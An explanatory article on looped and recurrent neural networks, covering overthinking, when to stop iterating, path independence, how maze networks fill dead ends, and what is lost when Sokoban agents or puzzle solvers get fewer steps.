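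The constrained networks also took longer to train. A constrained string network initially took 30 minutes and an ordinary one 10, though a later version of the code cut the constrained network's time to 19 minutes. On 9×9 mazes, the constrained networks often learned trivial solutions that failed on larger mazes, so Bear and colleagues trained them on 17×17 mazes and tested them on 33×33 ones. In chess, the constrained networks reached the same apparent ceiling as the older networks.

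A less strict method is to rescale the state after every iteration, which *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* calls outer normalization. In its Sudoku experiments, every state that converged with outer normalization was at a stable fixed point, and removing the effect of the rescaling made those points much less stable. After 500 iterations, the best networks with outer normalization scored 13 percentage points higher on Sudoku and 4.5 higher on chess than the best without it. The method doesn't guarantee a stable fixed point for every puzzle, and some networks with stable fixed points still did poorly.

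### Stopping before the damage

A network that overthinks could still be useful if we knew when to stop it. One option is to take its most confident answer, as Schwarzschild and colleagues did, but Bansal and colleagues found that this reduced overthinking only marginally.

Another option is to stop when the state hardly changes, but this can be misleading. In *Learning to Stop Overthinking at Test Time*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks to recognise objects in small photographs. In one network, the change in state per iteration fell to nearly zero after about 20 iterations, but the error on corrupted photographs kept rising.

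Small steps can still add up to a long distance. If the nth step has length 1/n, the steps shrink towards zero, but the first thousand add up to about 7.5, the first million to about 14.4, and the total has no upper limit. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* states that the answer is guaranteed to stay the same if the total length of all remaining steps is less than the distance from the current state to the nearest state with a different answer. Even then, the answer may be wrong, because a network can pass through a state that gives the right answer and then settle in one that doesn't.

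In learned halting, the network learns when to stop iterating. The best-known version, adaptive computation time, computes a halting score at each iteration and stops when the scores add up to almost one. Training penalizes extra iterations, because otherwise it would do little to make the network stop early. The strength of this penalty is hard to set. In experiments by Tran and colleagues, one network stopped after 3 iterations with a strong penalty and after about 18 with a weak one. A network with a slightly different design stopped after 2 with the same weak penalty.

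Tran and colleagues instead trained the networks to recognise both the object in a photograph and how far the photograph had been rotated (0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees). At test time, they don't have the object's label, but they know the rotation because they applied it themselves. They run the network for up to 100 iterations, find the iteration at which it predicts rotations most accurately, and use its object predictions from that iteration.

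Tran and colleagues trained the networks for 30 iterations on photographs with slight added noise, then tested them on 15 kinds of severe corruption, such as blur, fog and heavy noise. The Conv-GRU is a recurrent convolutional network with learned gates, and the Conv-LiGRU is their simplified version of it.

| Network | How it stops | Average iterations | Accuracy | Accuracy with the best possible choice |
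|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv-GRU | Learned halting, strong penalty | 3 | 49.9% | – |
| Conv-GRU | Learned halting, weak penalty | 17.8 | 50.6% | – |
| Conv-GRU | Rotation task | 19.6 | 51.5% | 52.5% |
| Conv-LiGRU | Learned halting, weak penalty | 2 | 50.4% | – |
| Conv-LiGRU | Rotation task | 23.6 | 52.5% | 52.9% |
| Recall network | Rotation task | 21 | 42.8% | 44.4% |

Using the rotation task to choose when to stop comes within two percentage points of the best possible choice for every network, and beats learned halting by one to two points. The choice of stopping point may not explain all of this advantage, because the halting penalty also changes what a network learns in training.

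Tran and colleagues say they aim to find the right amount of computation for each sample, but their procedure adds up rotation accuracy over a whole test set and picks one iteration count for all of it. It can therefore use more iterations for a set of foggy pictures than for a set of clear ones, but it can't adjust for how hard each foggy picture is. It may also fail when an object's orientation is difficult to see. For one noisy picture of a cat, the network became more confident that it was a cat while predicting the wrong rotation.

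They didn't test the method on mazes or strings. The rotation task would be a poor choice for mazes, because a maze has no right way up. A maze network would need a different task that gets easier and harder at the same iterations as finding the path.

### Looped models on Sudoku and mazes

Overthinking can persist in recent looped models even with recall. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau introduced in 2025, is a small looped transformer that adds the puzzle back in as it runs. In *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026) tested it on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard 9×9 Sudokus. Its accuracy peaked at 62.2% at a depth of 468 layers and fell to 58.1% at 1,872. The training schedule they describe comes to about 500 layers, so the peak was close to the training depth.

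This four-point fall is the net result of larger changes in both directions, as TRM lost the solutions to some puzzles while solving others. Li and colleagues followed the puzzles that TRM had solved in the first half of the run. Thirty-six updates after first solving them, it had lost the solution to 19.7% of them. After TRM found a solution, its state briefly settled, with the change per update falling to 3% of the state's size, but the change then rose to 10% and stayed there.

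Li and colleagues replaced the rule that each new output becomes the next state. In their model, InfiLoop, the block proposes a new state zₜ, and the model moves only part of the way towards it:

φₜ = φₜ₋₁ + γₜ(zₜ − φₜ₋₁)

This resembles the weighted average that Bear and colleagues use, but γₜ can change at every iteration. γₜ is close to one when the proposal's learned score is high compared with those of earlier proposals, and close to zero when the score is low. InfiLoop reached 90.9% at 1,872 layers, and every puzzle in the same comparison was still solved 36 updates later. Its accuracy continued to rise beyond 20,000 effective steps.

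The TRM in this comparison was weaker than the published version, which solves 74.7% of the puzzles, so the gap between the two curves probably overstates InfiLoop's advantage. The difference is much smaller on 1,000 hard 30×30 mazes, where InfiLoop solves 87.4% and the published TRM solves 85.3%.

*Think Shallow, Solve Deep* tests a change to the training loss instead. It adds a penalty on the size of the last update, which pushes the network to stop updating once it has an answer. The networks used 16 iterations in training and up to 128 in testing. On Sudokus with more blanks than those in training, networks with the penalty solved 19% at 16 iterations and 34% at the best higher iteration count. Without the penalty, the same design went from 1% to 3%. Most of these harder Sudokus have several valid solutions, and any of them counted as correct, so the gain is mainly in finding a legal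 way to fill the grid.

Another task was to find which points in a small graph can be reached from a given start. Removing the penalty didn't lower the best accuracy on this task, but accuracy then fell by up to 37 percentage points by iteration 128. The penalty has to apply to the state itself. When the researchers penalised only changes in the answer, the networks solved none of the harder Sudokus.

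The paper also compares many designs by whether small differences between states shrink, stay about the same or grow. Among the trained networks that had learned their task, 17 shrank these differences, and none of them lost more than 0.4 points when run longer. Among the rest, 30% of the networks that kept the differences about the same lost more than 10 points, as did 22% of those that let them grow. One network trained on mazes lost 98 points. The penalty doesn't make every design settle, and on mazes the outcome depended on the random starting weights.

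Other 2026 results on Sudoku also show gains beyond the training depth. *Recursive Scaling in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) trained a model to fill in the grid over several rounds, with two loops per round. When run for five rounds, the model produced valid solutions for 83.2% of puzzles with two loops per round and 91.6% with three, almost as many as a model trained with three (92.4%). One extra loop is too small a change to test for overthinking. *Thinking with Looped Flows* (2026) reports that its models remain stable over longer runs, based on about 65,000 puzzles from Sudoku-Extreme.

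## What procedure does a maze network repeat, and does it settle on an answer?

The best-studied maze network with recall appears to erase dead ends until only the route is left. It finds the answer from very different starting states, although its internal state usually keeps alternating between two values rather than settling. The procedure works on huge mazes of the kind the network trained on, but it fails on many 9×9 mazes where the start isn't a dead end or the corridors form a loop, and more iterations don't help.

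### Filling in dead ends

Dead-end filling solves a maze by elimination. Each round fills in every open square that has only one open neighbour, except the start and the goal. Filling a square can turn the next one into a dead end, so the rounds repeat until nothing changes. The research post *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models* describes a recurrent convolutional network that seems to work this way, discarding dead-end squares at each step.

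In this small maze, letters are squares, lines are openings between them, S is the start and G is the goal:

```
S - a - b - c - G
    |   |
    d   e - f - h
        |
        i
```

| Round | Open squares at the start of the round | Squares filled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S, a, b, c, G, d, e, f, h, i | d, h, i |
| 2 | S, a, b, c, G, e, f | f |
| 3 | S, a, b, c, G, e | e |
| 4 | S, a, b, c, G | None |

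Square e leads to two dead ends, i and f–h. The first round removes i and h, the second removes f, and the third removes e. The number of rounds is therefore the number of squares from the route to the farthest tip of a branch, here three (e, f and h). The length of the route makes no difference, so the maze would still take three rounds with 100 more squares between c and G. One more square beyond h would make it four.

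The shared block can carry a signal about two and a half squares per iteration, so it could fill more than one square at a time, and a round doesn't have to correspond to one iteration of the network. The longest branch, like the longest route, can grow with the maze's area, which may partly explain why the number of iterations needed grows faster than the maze's width.

### How closely the network follows the rule

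Some early evidence came from a network's output after each iteration. In one maze, Schwarzschild and colleagues saw two possible routes at first and then only one, and a few pixels kept flipping after the answer was correct. The network seems to have been eliminating wrong routes, but other procedures could produce the same outputs.

Knutson and colleagues more systematically compared a trained network from Bansal's group with an ordinary program they wrote for dead-end filling. The network, which they call DT-Net, uses recall and was trained with progressive loss. The two outputs agreed on 98.8% of 143,000 mazes of different sizes, with and without loops.

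A network could achieve much of this agreement without filling dead ends. A maze without loops has only one correct answer, so any good solver would agree with the program. In a maze with so many openings that it has hardly any dead ends, the program leaves nearly everything open, and so would a network that copied the open squares. The most informative mazes have a few loops and plenty of dead ends, because there the program removes the dead ends but still gives a wrong answer. Agreement was nearly perfect across the whole range of mazes, and DT-Net generally gave the same wrong answers as the program.

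This is strong evidence about what DT-Net outputs, at least when the start is a dead end, but weaker evidence about the steps in between, since different procedures can produce the same result. A stricter test would compare the network with the program round by round. Knutson and colleagues say that *Algorithm Design for Learned Algorithms* (2023), by Schwarzschild and others, offers some evidence of this kind.

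### Disturbing the network during a run

Networks with recall still solve 13×13 mazes after random noise damages their state. Bansal and colleagues also tried two changes more drastic than noise. They replaced the whole state with zeros, and in a separate test they ran the network on one maze for 50 iterations, then replaced its state with the one from 50 iterations on a different maze. The table shows the average number of iterations needed to solve a maze, with the best accuracy in brackets.

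| Network | Undisturbed | State erased | State swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 27.7 (87%) | – (0%) | – (0%) |
| Progressive loss only | 16.9 (95%) | – (0%) | – (0%) |
| Recall only | 23.5 (100%) | 35.0 (96%) | 33.9 (97%) |
| Recall and progressive loss | 22.1 (100%) | 22.5 (100%) | 28.8 (100%) |

The main text says the researchers erased the state after 50 iterations, but the appendix says they erased it after the first. Either way, a network with recall doesn't need its initial state.

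In another test, Bansal and colleagues moved the end of the maze two steps closer to the start after 50 iterations. Networks with recall corrected their answers within a few iterations. Dead-end filling would do the same, because the part of the route beyond the new end becomes a short dead end.

The swap is harder to explain. In the simplest form of dead-end filling, a filled square stays filled, so a state from another maze could permanently block the correct route. Rechecking every square in each round wouldn't fix this. Suppose every square in the small maze except S and G starts filled. Square a then has only one open neighbour, S, c has only G, and b has none, so all three still count as dead ends and the route never reopens.

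A slightly more complex procedure would recover. At every opening, the network could record whether the start or the goal lies beyond it, and keep updating these records from the ones farther along. In a maze without loops, the outermost records depend only on the puzzle, so they are correct after one update. The next ones are correct after two, and eventually correct records replace all the wrong ones. The route then consists of the squares between the start and the goal, as in dead-end filling. Nobody appears to have tested whether DT-Net stores anything like this, but given the swap test, networks of this kind are unlikely to follow the simplest version of the rule.

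### Path independence

Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) studied this kind of recovery more generally in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*. They call a network path independent if, for a given puzzle, it ends up behaving the same way whatever state it starts from. In the earlier one-number example, the update is path independent with a = 0.9 but not with a = 1.02.

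Equilibrium models are designed to reach a fixed point, a state that the shared block leaves unchanged. Such a model can repeat the block many times, as a deep-thinking network does, or use a numerical solver designed to find a fixed point in fewer steps. Path independence doesn't require a fixed point, since a network that always enters the same cycle is also path independent.

Anil and colleagues hypothesized that, among networks that fit the training data, path-independent ones gain more from extra iterations. If the end state doesn't depend on the starting state, a harder puzzle may need only more iterations, and early errors don't affect the end state. Such a network needs recall to retain information about the puzzle.

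They measure path independence with the asymptotic alignment score. For two puzzles, the calculation is:

1. Run the network on both puzzles from a state of zeros, and call the end states z₁ and z₂.
2. Run it on the first puzzle again, starting from z₂, and on the second puzzle, starting from z₁. Call the new end states z₁′ and z₂′.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity of z₁ and z₁′, which is z₁ · z₁′ / (‖z₁‖‖z₁′‖), and do the same for z₂ and z₂′.
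4. Average the two results.

A score of 1 means that, on every puzzle, the network reached end states pointing in the same direction from both starting states. The test is much like Bansal and colleagues' swap, but it compares internal states instead of answers.

A network that passes this test might still fail from some unusual starting state, so Anil and colleagues used an optimizer to search for starting states that would make the network fail as badly as possible.

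| Task and network | Score | Accuracy | Score after search | Accuracy after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13×13 mazes, path independent | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 13×13 mazes, path dependent | 0.32 | 87.1% | 0.09 | 0% |
| 64-bit strings, path independent | 0.99 | 100% | 0.99 | 100% |
| 64-bit strings, path dependent | 0.62 | 66.7% | 0.18 | 0% |

The search found bad starting states for the low-scoring networks and none for the high-scoring ones. This supports using the score as a measure, although failing to find a bad starting state doesn't prove that none exists.

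### Does path independence explain the gains from iterating longer?

Anil and colleagues trained networks on 32-bit strings, varying the number of iterations, the learning rate and other settings. They tested them on strings of 16 to 256 bits, using up to 512 solver steps. With that many steps, networks with higher alignment scores were more accurate. With only as many steps as in training, all the networks did very poorly on the longer strings. Extra steps sometimes made low-scoring networks worse, but not path-independent ones. Scores and accuracy were also related on mazes, blurred handwritten digits, matrix inversion and a simple task on graphs.

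To test whether path independence causes the improvement, they retrained 12 of the string networks in three ways. The first started half the training examples from random noise instead of zeros, and the second varied the number of iterations at random. Both changes raised the alignment scores and the accuracy. The third penalized networks for reaching similar end states from different starting states, and it lowered both measures.

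The experiment is better evidence than the correlation alone, but each change may also affect accuracy in other ways. For example, training with varying numbers of iterations directly prepares a network for longer runs. The noisy starts are more convincing because they don't lengthen training runs. Some networks trained with noisy starts for only six iterations did poorly after six iterations, even on strings of the training length. After many more iterations, they solved those strings perfectly and 64-bit strings almost perfectly.

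The relation also held for individual strings. In the networks trained with noisy starts, correct answers usually came with high alignment scores. Most of the low scores came from runs where the solver diverged, moving ever farther from any stable state. Anil and colleagues suggest using the score to check an answer when the correct one is unknown. But a high score can show only that the network reliably reaches the same end state, which may give a wrong answer.

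### Fixed points and cycles

Bansal and colleagues concluded that their networks with recall converge to a fixed point, because the state changed less and less with each iteration. Anil and colleagues found that one of their maze networks could enter a cycle and still give the right answer. Knutson and colleagues measured how often this happens in DT-Net and PI-Net, a path-independent network from Anil's group. Each network has about 780,000 parameters.

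The researchers ran both networks for 3,400 iterations on 100 mazes of each size and treated the last 400 states as points in a high-dimensional space. They then used topological data analysis, which describes the shape of a set of points. The method grows a ball around each point and counts the separate clusters and holes that persist over a wide range of ball sizes. A network that settles on a fixed point produces one cluster and no holes, one that alternates between two states produces two clusters, and one that cycles around a loop of states produces a hole.

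The table shows how many of the 100 mazes of each size led DT-Net to each kind of behaviour.

| Behaviour of DT-Net's state | Clusters | Holes | 9×9 | 19×19 | 29×29 | 39×39 | 49×49 | 59×59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | 1 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One loop | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternates between two points | 2 | 0 | 79 | 88 | 95 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| Two clusters, one with a hole | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
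| Alternates between two loops | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

PI-Net reached a fixed point on all 600 mazes, but DT-Net reached one on only 15, all of them 9×9. DT-Net's result is consistent with the shrinking changes between iterations that Bansal and colleagues saw, because the changes can shrink and then level off above zero. When the state alternates between two points, for example, the change at every iteration equals the distance between them.

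A cycle does no harm if the output head gives the same answer for every state in it. In the maze network that Anil and colleagues examined, the cycles were also small, changing the state by about 0.5% to 1.5% of its size. Two states that close together have a cosine similarity above 0.999, so a network can cycle and still have an alignment score close to 1.

Cycles do matter if the network is supposed to stop once its state hardly changes. If the state keeps jumping between two points that are too far apart, the network never stops, even though the answer may have been correct for thousands of iterations.

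Knutson and colleagues found no relation between a network's limiting behaviour and its accuracy. With 3,000 iterations, DT-Net solved every test maze up to 99×99, although its state rarely reached a fixed point. PI-Net reached a fixed point on every 69×69 maze they examined but didn't solve them all. A fixed point is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct answer. Because DT-Net made no mistakes on these mazes, we can't tell from them whether some of its cycles are more likely than others to produce errors.

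PI-Net's results also depend on its solver, which needs enough memory for more steps to be useful. The solver uses Broyden's method, which builds up an estimate of how the block responds to changes in the state, and a setting limits how detailed that estimate can be. With this set to 40, apparently the original value, PI-Net failed on every 49×49 maze. Knutson and colleagues raised it to 1,000, which requires storing 1,000 states.

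### Mazes that start at a junction

The start is a dead end in every maze in the original training data. Knutson and colleagues also tested mazes with the start at a random position other than the end or the positions next to it. On 9×9 mazes, DT-Net's accuracy fell from 100% to 72% and PI-Net's from 100% to 94%. More iterations didn't help, and the failure rate stayed about the same on larger mazes.

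Some random starts are dead ends, which DT-Net handles well, so it must fail on more than 28% of the 9×9 mazes whose start has several neighbours. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of neighbours rose.

Dead-end filling would solve all these mazes, so DT-Net can't be following the rule exactly. Its mistakes often occurred at the start or right next to it, and training may explain why. In the training mazes, the start has only one open square next to it, which is always on the route. A network could therefore learn to mark every open square next to the start. When the start is a junction, this would also mark the first square of each wrong branch. But Knutson and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and it wouldn't account for cases where the network left out large parts of the route.

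### Mazes with loops

Knutson and colleagues created loops by generating an ordinary maze and then opening each remaining wall between neighbouring junctions with a fixed probability. They counted an answer as correct only if it was a valid path of the shortest possible length.

A single loop anywhere in the maze makes the answer from dead-end filling wrong. For example, opening the wall between d and e in the small maze joins squares a, b, e and d in a loop. Dead-end filling removes h and i in the first round and f in the second, then stops. The loop's squares remain because each has at least two open neighbours, so the answer contains both the direct step from a to b and the detour through d and e. A loop away from the route would also remain, along with the corridor leading to it.

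Even a small chance of opening each wall can put loops in most mazes. A 9×9 maze has 25 junctions and 40 places where neighbouring junctions could connect. The original maze uses 24 of these, which leaves 16 walls. If each wall has a 10% chance of opening, about 81% of mazes (1 − 0.9¹⁶) contain at least one loop, and dead-end filling fails on all of them.

DT-Net's accuracy fell rapidly as loops became more common, and PI-Net's fell in almost the same way. DT-Net's answers often contained whole loops, and its outputs didn't change after 30 iterations. PI-Net's answers usually looked like the result of dead-end filling with some pieces missing, especially in mazes that were large or had many loops.

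DT-Net can solve a 99×99 maze by running for 3,000 iterations, 100 times as many as in training, yet fail on a 9×9 maze with one extra opening. Its success on larger mazes shows that its procedure can be repeated for a long time, but the procedure still relies on the maze having exactly one path left once every dead end is removed, as the training mazes do.

Knutson and colleagues then trained new networks on 9×9 mazes with different numbers of loops. They used the DT-Net design, a simpler equilibrium model called IT-Net and a 30-layer feed-forward network, and trained each on 90,000 mazes. Giving each wall a 1% chance of being opened was enough to improve overall accuracy sharply, particularly for DT-Net. At that setting, about 15% of the training mazes (more than 13,000) contain a loop, although the researchers describe this as a tiny amount of diversity.

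The sudden improvement might mean DT-Net had switched to a different procedure, but Knutson and colleagues couldn't identify one. IT-Net did better on loops than the other networks even when its training mazes had none, though in one example it found a valid path longer than necessary. As the proportion of loops in training increased, DT-Net and IT-Net solved more of the test mazes overall but got worse at extrapolating to larger ones.

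## What is lost when steps are taken away?

A deep-thinking network that stops early usually gives a partly finished answer, such as a bit string that is correct only up to a point or a maze with too many routes marked. For the Sokoban agent, most of the evidence comes from comparing separately trained agents. Agents without memory still solve nearly all the easy levels but fewer of the hard ones. Both kinds of network can also fail after losing steps for reasons that reveal little about how they solve problems.

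### Early answers from deep-thinking networks

A deep-thinking network can give an answer after any iteration, so we can see from a single run what it would have lost by stopping sooner. On a 40-bit string, one of the networks that Schwarzschild and colleagues trained reached the last bits only at iteration 11. If it had stopped halfway, the beginning of its output would have been correct and the end still undecided.

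Stopping early reduces accuracy less on short strings than on long ones. Networks trained with 10 iterations on 44-bit strings solved every 16-bit test string after only four iterations. In these networks, information needs at least 10 iterations to cross a 44-bit string and at least three to cross a 16-bit one, so the networks seem to work almost as fast as their filters allow.

Accuracy can jump even when progress is gradual, because a string counts as correct only if every bit is right. Suppose a network settles a 48-bit string from start to end and guesses each remaining bit at random:

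| Bits still unsettled | Share of bits correct | Chance that the whole string is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 50% | Practically zero |
| 24 | 75% | 0.000006% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 96% | 6% |
| 2 | 98% | 25% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

This network's score stays near zero for most of the run, then rises sharply over the last four bits. The rate on 512-bit strings is roughly two bits per iteration, so the rise takes about two iterations. A sudden rise in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the network found the solution suddenly.

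How much accuracy is lost by stopping early also depends on training. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, progressive loss roughly halved the number of iterations that networks with recall needed on 512-bit strings. If networks trained with and without it were all stopped at iteration 200, those trained without it would solve far fewer strings, although they only needed more iterations. Before about iteration 100, neither kind could solve more than half of the strings on average, because the last bit would still be a guess.

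Accuracy on mazes climbs more gradually, probably because some routes are much longer than others. In the earlier example, the share of 13×13 mazes solved rose from about half to more than 70% over five iterations.

Stopping the network early on a maze can leave more than one route marked. In the example from Schwarzschild and colleagues described earlier, the network's answer still contained two routes at iteration 4 and only the correct one by iteration 7.

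In the chess example, the output stayed almost blank for much longer. After one iteration, the network gave every square the same score, and the output looked much the same through iteration 14. At iteration 15, the network favoured several destinations for one of Black's rooks, along with a queen move that would give check. Over the next iterations, the scores settled first on the rook and then on its destination. The network may have made progress before iteration 15 that its output did not show, so the change may have been less sudden than it looks.

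### Training with fewer iterations

Bansal and colleagues also trained separate string networks with different maximum numbers of iterations. Accuracy on 512-bit strings rose steadily as the maximum increased to 30, then levelled off. These networks have different weights, so the ones with a lower maximum may have learned a worse procedure. The result therefore doesn't show what a trained network loses when it stops early.

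With too few iterations, a network can't even learn its training problems. Schwarzschild and colleagues report that networks with ordinary filters need at least N layers to fit strings of N bits, while networks with dilated filters can do it with fewer. Dilation adds no layers or weights, so the shallow networks with ordinary filters had enough layers to process the string but couldn't carry information far enough along it.

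### Taking ticks or memory from a trained Sokoban agent

In the experiments with thinking steps, the DRC(3,3) agent did 4.7 points worse on medium levels without a six-step wait than with one. This difference doesn't show how the agent would play with fewer than the three ticks per move it had in training.

A direct test would be to run a trained DRC(3,3) with only one or two ticks at every environment step. With one tick, local information would travel three squares per move instead of nine. Since the decoded plan improves from tick to tick, the agent would usually act on a worse plan and carry it into the next move.

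Taufeeque and colleagues also found four channels in the top layer that represent the next move at the final tick. If these channels are not ready after the first tick, the agent could choose a bad move even when the rest of its memory holds a good plan.

Making each decision slightly worse could also cause a large fall in the solve rate, because small errors add up over an episode. If having fewer ticks gave each move an extra 1% chance of making the level unsolvable, the agent would get through a 30-move solution without such a mistake only 74% of the time (0.99³⁰).

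Wiping the agent's memory between moves would be a different test. The agent would lose no information about the game, because the board shows every wall, box and target, but it would have to compute its plan again at every move.

An agent without memory could also get stuck. Whenever it returned to a position, it would compute the same probabilities for its next move as before. Pacing would no longer give it extra time to plan, and it could break the cycle only by randomly choosing a different move.

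In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues ran a partial version of this test by repeatedly erasing the path channels. The large fall in the solve rate shows that the trained agent relies heavily on plans carried over from earlier moves. A full reset might do more or less damage, because the untouched channels in the partial test kept old information that could conflict with the newly computed plan.

### Agents trained without a memory

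Guez and colleagues selected the medium levels using a DRC(1,1) without memory, which made one layer update per move. It solved about 95% of the easy levels, so most of those evidently don't require computation carried over from earlier moves.

One layer update can be enough because the fully connected layers after it take in the whole board. The board also shows the agent's progress, since each push changes the remaining puzzle. But an agent that had learned to rely on memory could lose far more performance without it.

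The medium levels are a poor place to compare this agent with others, because they are the levels it failed. Suppose the agent has probability p of solving a certain level in one attempt. The level enters the medium set if the agent fails ten times, which has probability

(1 − p)¹⁰

if the attempts are independent. A level that the agent solves half the time gets through the filter only 0.1% of the time, while one that it solves 10% of the time gets through 35% of the time. Failing ten attempts can't be more likely than failing one, so at most about 5% of generated levels can enter the set. The medium levels are therefore among the hardest few percent for an agent without a memory, and they may exaggerate how much memory helps in Sokoban generally.

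Taufeeque and colleagues compared their DRC(3,3) with a ResNet, a feed-forward network in which some connections skip layers. The ResNet has 27 convolutional layers and 3.07 million parameters, while the DRC makes nine layer updates per move and has 1.29 million parameters. The ResNet is deeper and larger, but it has to start from scratch at every move.

| Training steps | ResNet, easy levels | DRC(3,3), easy levels | ResNet, medium levels | DRC(3,3), medium levels |
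|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 87.8% | 95.4% | 18.6% | 47.9% |
| 500 million | 93.1% | 97.9% | 39.7% | 66.6% |
| 1 billion | 95.4% | 99.2% | 50.0% | 70.4% |
| 2 billion | 97.9% | 99.3% | 59.4% | 76.6% |

After the same amount of training, the DRC solved far more medium levels than the ResNet. Much of this lead seems to come from the DRC learning faster. When both networks solved 95.4% of the easy levels, the ResNet solved slightly more medium levels (50.0% against 47.9%), but when both solved 97.9% of the easy levels, the DRC led on medium levels by seven percentage points.

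These matches are approximate because the easy scores come from only 1,000 levels. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude from a larger set of saved networks that ResNets and DRCs with similar results on easier levels also perform similarly on harder ones. This evidence suggests that an agent trained without a memory learns more slowly and plays worse overall, but has no clear weakness specific to hard levels.

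Guez and colleagues had also found that their DRC(3,3) learned much faster than their ResNet. After 20 million steps of training, the DRC solved 80% of easy levels and the ResNet 14%. After a billion steps, they solved 99% and 96%. On a simpler task, which was to find a path through a 32×32 grid with obstacles, the DRC was compared with a more closely matched feed-forward network that had a similar number of weights and used a similar amount of computation. After 10 million steps, the feed-forward network solved 90% of the grids and the DRC 99%.

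The ResNet's decoded plan develops within a single pass and doesn't improve from move to move. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer, the F1 score rose over the first four layers to 63.9%. A probe that used all the layers scored 84.5%, which suggests that different layers compute different parts of the plan.

### Agents trained with fewer layers or ticks

DRC(1,1) keeps its memory but makes only one layer update per move. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe on it to predict future box pushes. The probe reached an F1 score of 72.3% and was worse at predicting distant moves than the probe on DRC(3,3).

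We can't attribute this to the missing ticks, because DRC(1,1) also has fewer layers and about 300,000 fewer parameters. Training may also have contributed. Taufeeque and colleagues matched the published learning curves for DRC(3,3) and the ResNet, but not for DRC(1,1), and their training was less stable than in the original experiments.

DRC(9,1) runs one tick per move, but it has nine layers, so it still performs nine layer updates. Guez and colleagues trained it directly on medium levels, where it learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) at first but eventually did better, solving 94% of levels after a billion training steps compared with 91.5% for DRC(3,3).

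An agent can therefore play well without repeating its layers within a move, provided it has enough layers and is trained that way. Removing two of the three ticks from a trained DRC(3,3) would be very different, because it would still have only three layers, not nine. The number of updates per move doesn't fully explain performance, since DRC(1,9) also makes nine and did worse than both DRC(3,3) and DRC(9,1).

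A search program outside the network can make up for some of the missing computation. Guez and colleagues used a DRC(1,1) to guide a tree search, which explores many possible sequences of moves. The guided search solved 94% of the hard levels in 10 hours, while DRC(9,1) on its own solved 80% in less than 48 minutes.

### Small recursive puzzle solvers

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced a network of the same name (HRM), which was trained on only 1,000 examples in the main Sudoku experiments. HRM has 27 million parameters in two transformer modules, one low-level and one high-level. Each module keeps its own state (*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, 2026). HRM runs in segments and refines its answer in each one.

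*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) found that on Maze-Hard, a set of 30×30 mazes, HRM's successful runs nearly always reached the solution in the first few segments. Progress on Sudoku was more complicated, possibly because the cells constrain one another in more ways. This suggests that cutting the later segments would reduce accuracy only slightly on mazes but more on Sudoku.

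The same paper found that HRM sometimes fails because it is drawn towards a wrong state, rather than because it runs out of segments. This happened less often on mazes than on Sudoku. Two methods raised accuracy on both puzzles without needing longer individual runs. One used 10 copies of the network saved during the second half of training, and the other gave the network an equivalent version of the puzzle, such as a maze with its start and end swapped.

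The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) sometimes reaches a correct Sudoku answer and then changes it to a wrong one in later loops. Running fewer loops could therefore lose some correct answers and preserve others, and the change in overall accuracy would show only the net effect.

Cutting loops in training is also different from cutting them when the network answers. Training the masked diffusion model described earlier with two loops per round instead of three lowered its Sudoku score by less than a point, as long as the model used all three when answering.

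The way researchers score these puzzles can make early stopping look worse than it is. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) points out that a Maze-Hard puzzle may have several equally short paths, but the answer key contains only one. A network could find a valid path early and still get no credit. The paper therefore also uses Maze-Unique, a set of mazes with only one path from start to goal.

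A lower score on ARC tasks after cutting loops would also be hard to interpret. In each task, the solver sees a few examples of a grid being transformed and has to apply the same rule to a new grid, and the rules vary widely between tasks. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* leaves ARC tasks out of its experiments on removing parts of the computation because this variation would make the effects hard to interpret.

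### Why a loss is weak evidence

A network stopped before its usual readout may have computed the answer but be unable to output it. Ordinary training scores a deep-thinking network only on its output after the last iteration, so the output head is not trained to decode earlier states. This could explain why the chess output stayed almost blank through iteration 14.

Progressive loss only partly solves this problem. It scores an answer after n + k iterations, where n and k are random. With a maximum of 30, the probability that this happens by iteration 10 is the average over n of the chance that k is small enough:

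P(n + k ≤ 10) = (1/30) × [10/30 + 9/29 + … + 1/21] ≈ 0.07

Training therefore scores such an early answer in only about 7% of batches. On mazes, Bansal and colleagues also gave progressive loss a weight of 0.01, so these early answers had very little influence on training.

One way to check for this problem is to train a new probe for each stopping point, as Taufeeque and colleagues did for each layer of the ResNet. If the probe can decode the answer at iteration 10 and the output head can't, the network has computed the answer but can't yet output it. The probe has to be simple, or it could do the remaining computation itself. Bush and colleagues trained their probes on the agent's memory after the third tick of each step, so those probes may underestimate how much of the plan exists after the first or second tick.

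A network stopped early may also fail because information hasn't had time to cross the puzzle. This is true whether the network fills dead ends, compares several routes or spreads a signal outward from the start. All of these procedures fail if they stop too soon, so we can't infer from the failure which one the network uses.

The problems that the network fails first are more informative. In the corridor levels that Bush and colleagues built, an agent given a shorter wait fails on the longest corridors first. On bit strings, stopping the network early makes the end of the answer go wrong first. A faulty readout could damage short and long problems alike, so these patterns suggest that the network was partway through a computation. But they would fit any procedure that works outward step by step, including one that never compares alternatives.

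Restoring the steps is another useful check. The string networks from Anil and colleagues did poorly after six iterations but well after many more, so they had learned a procedure that worked but needed more iterations to finish it.

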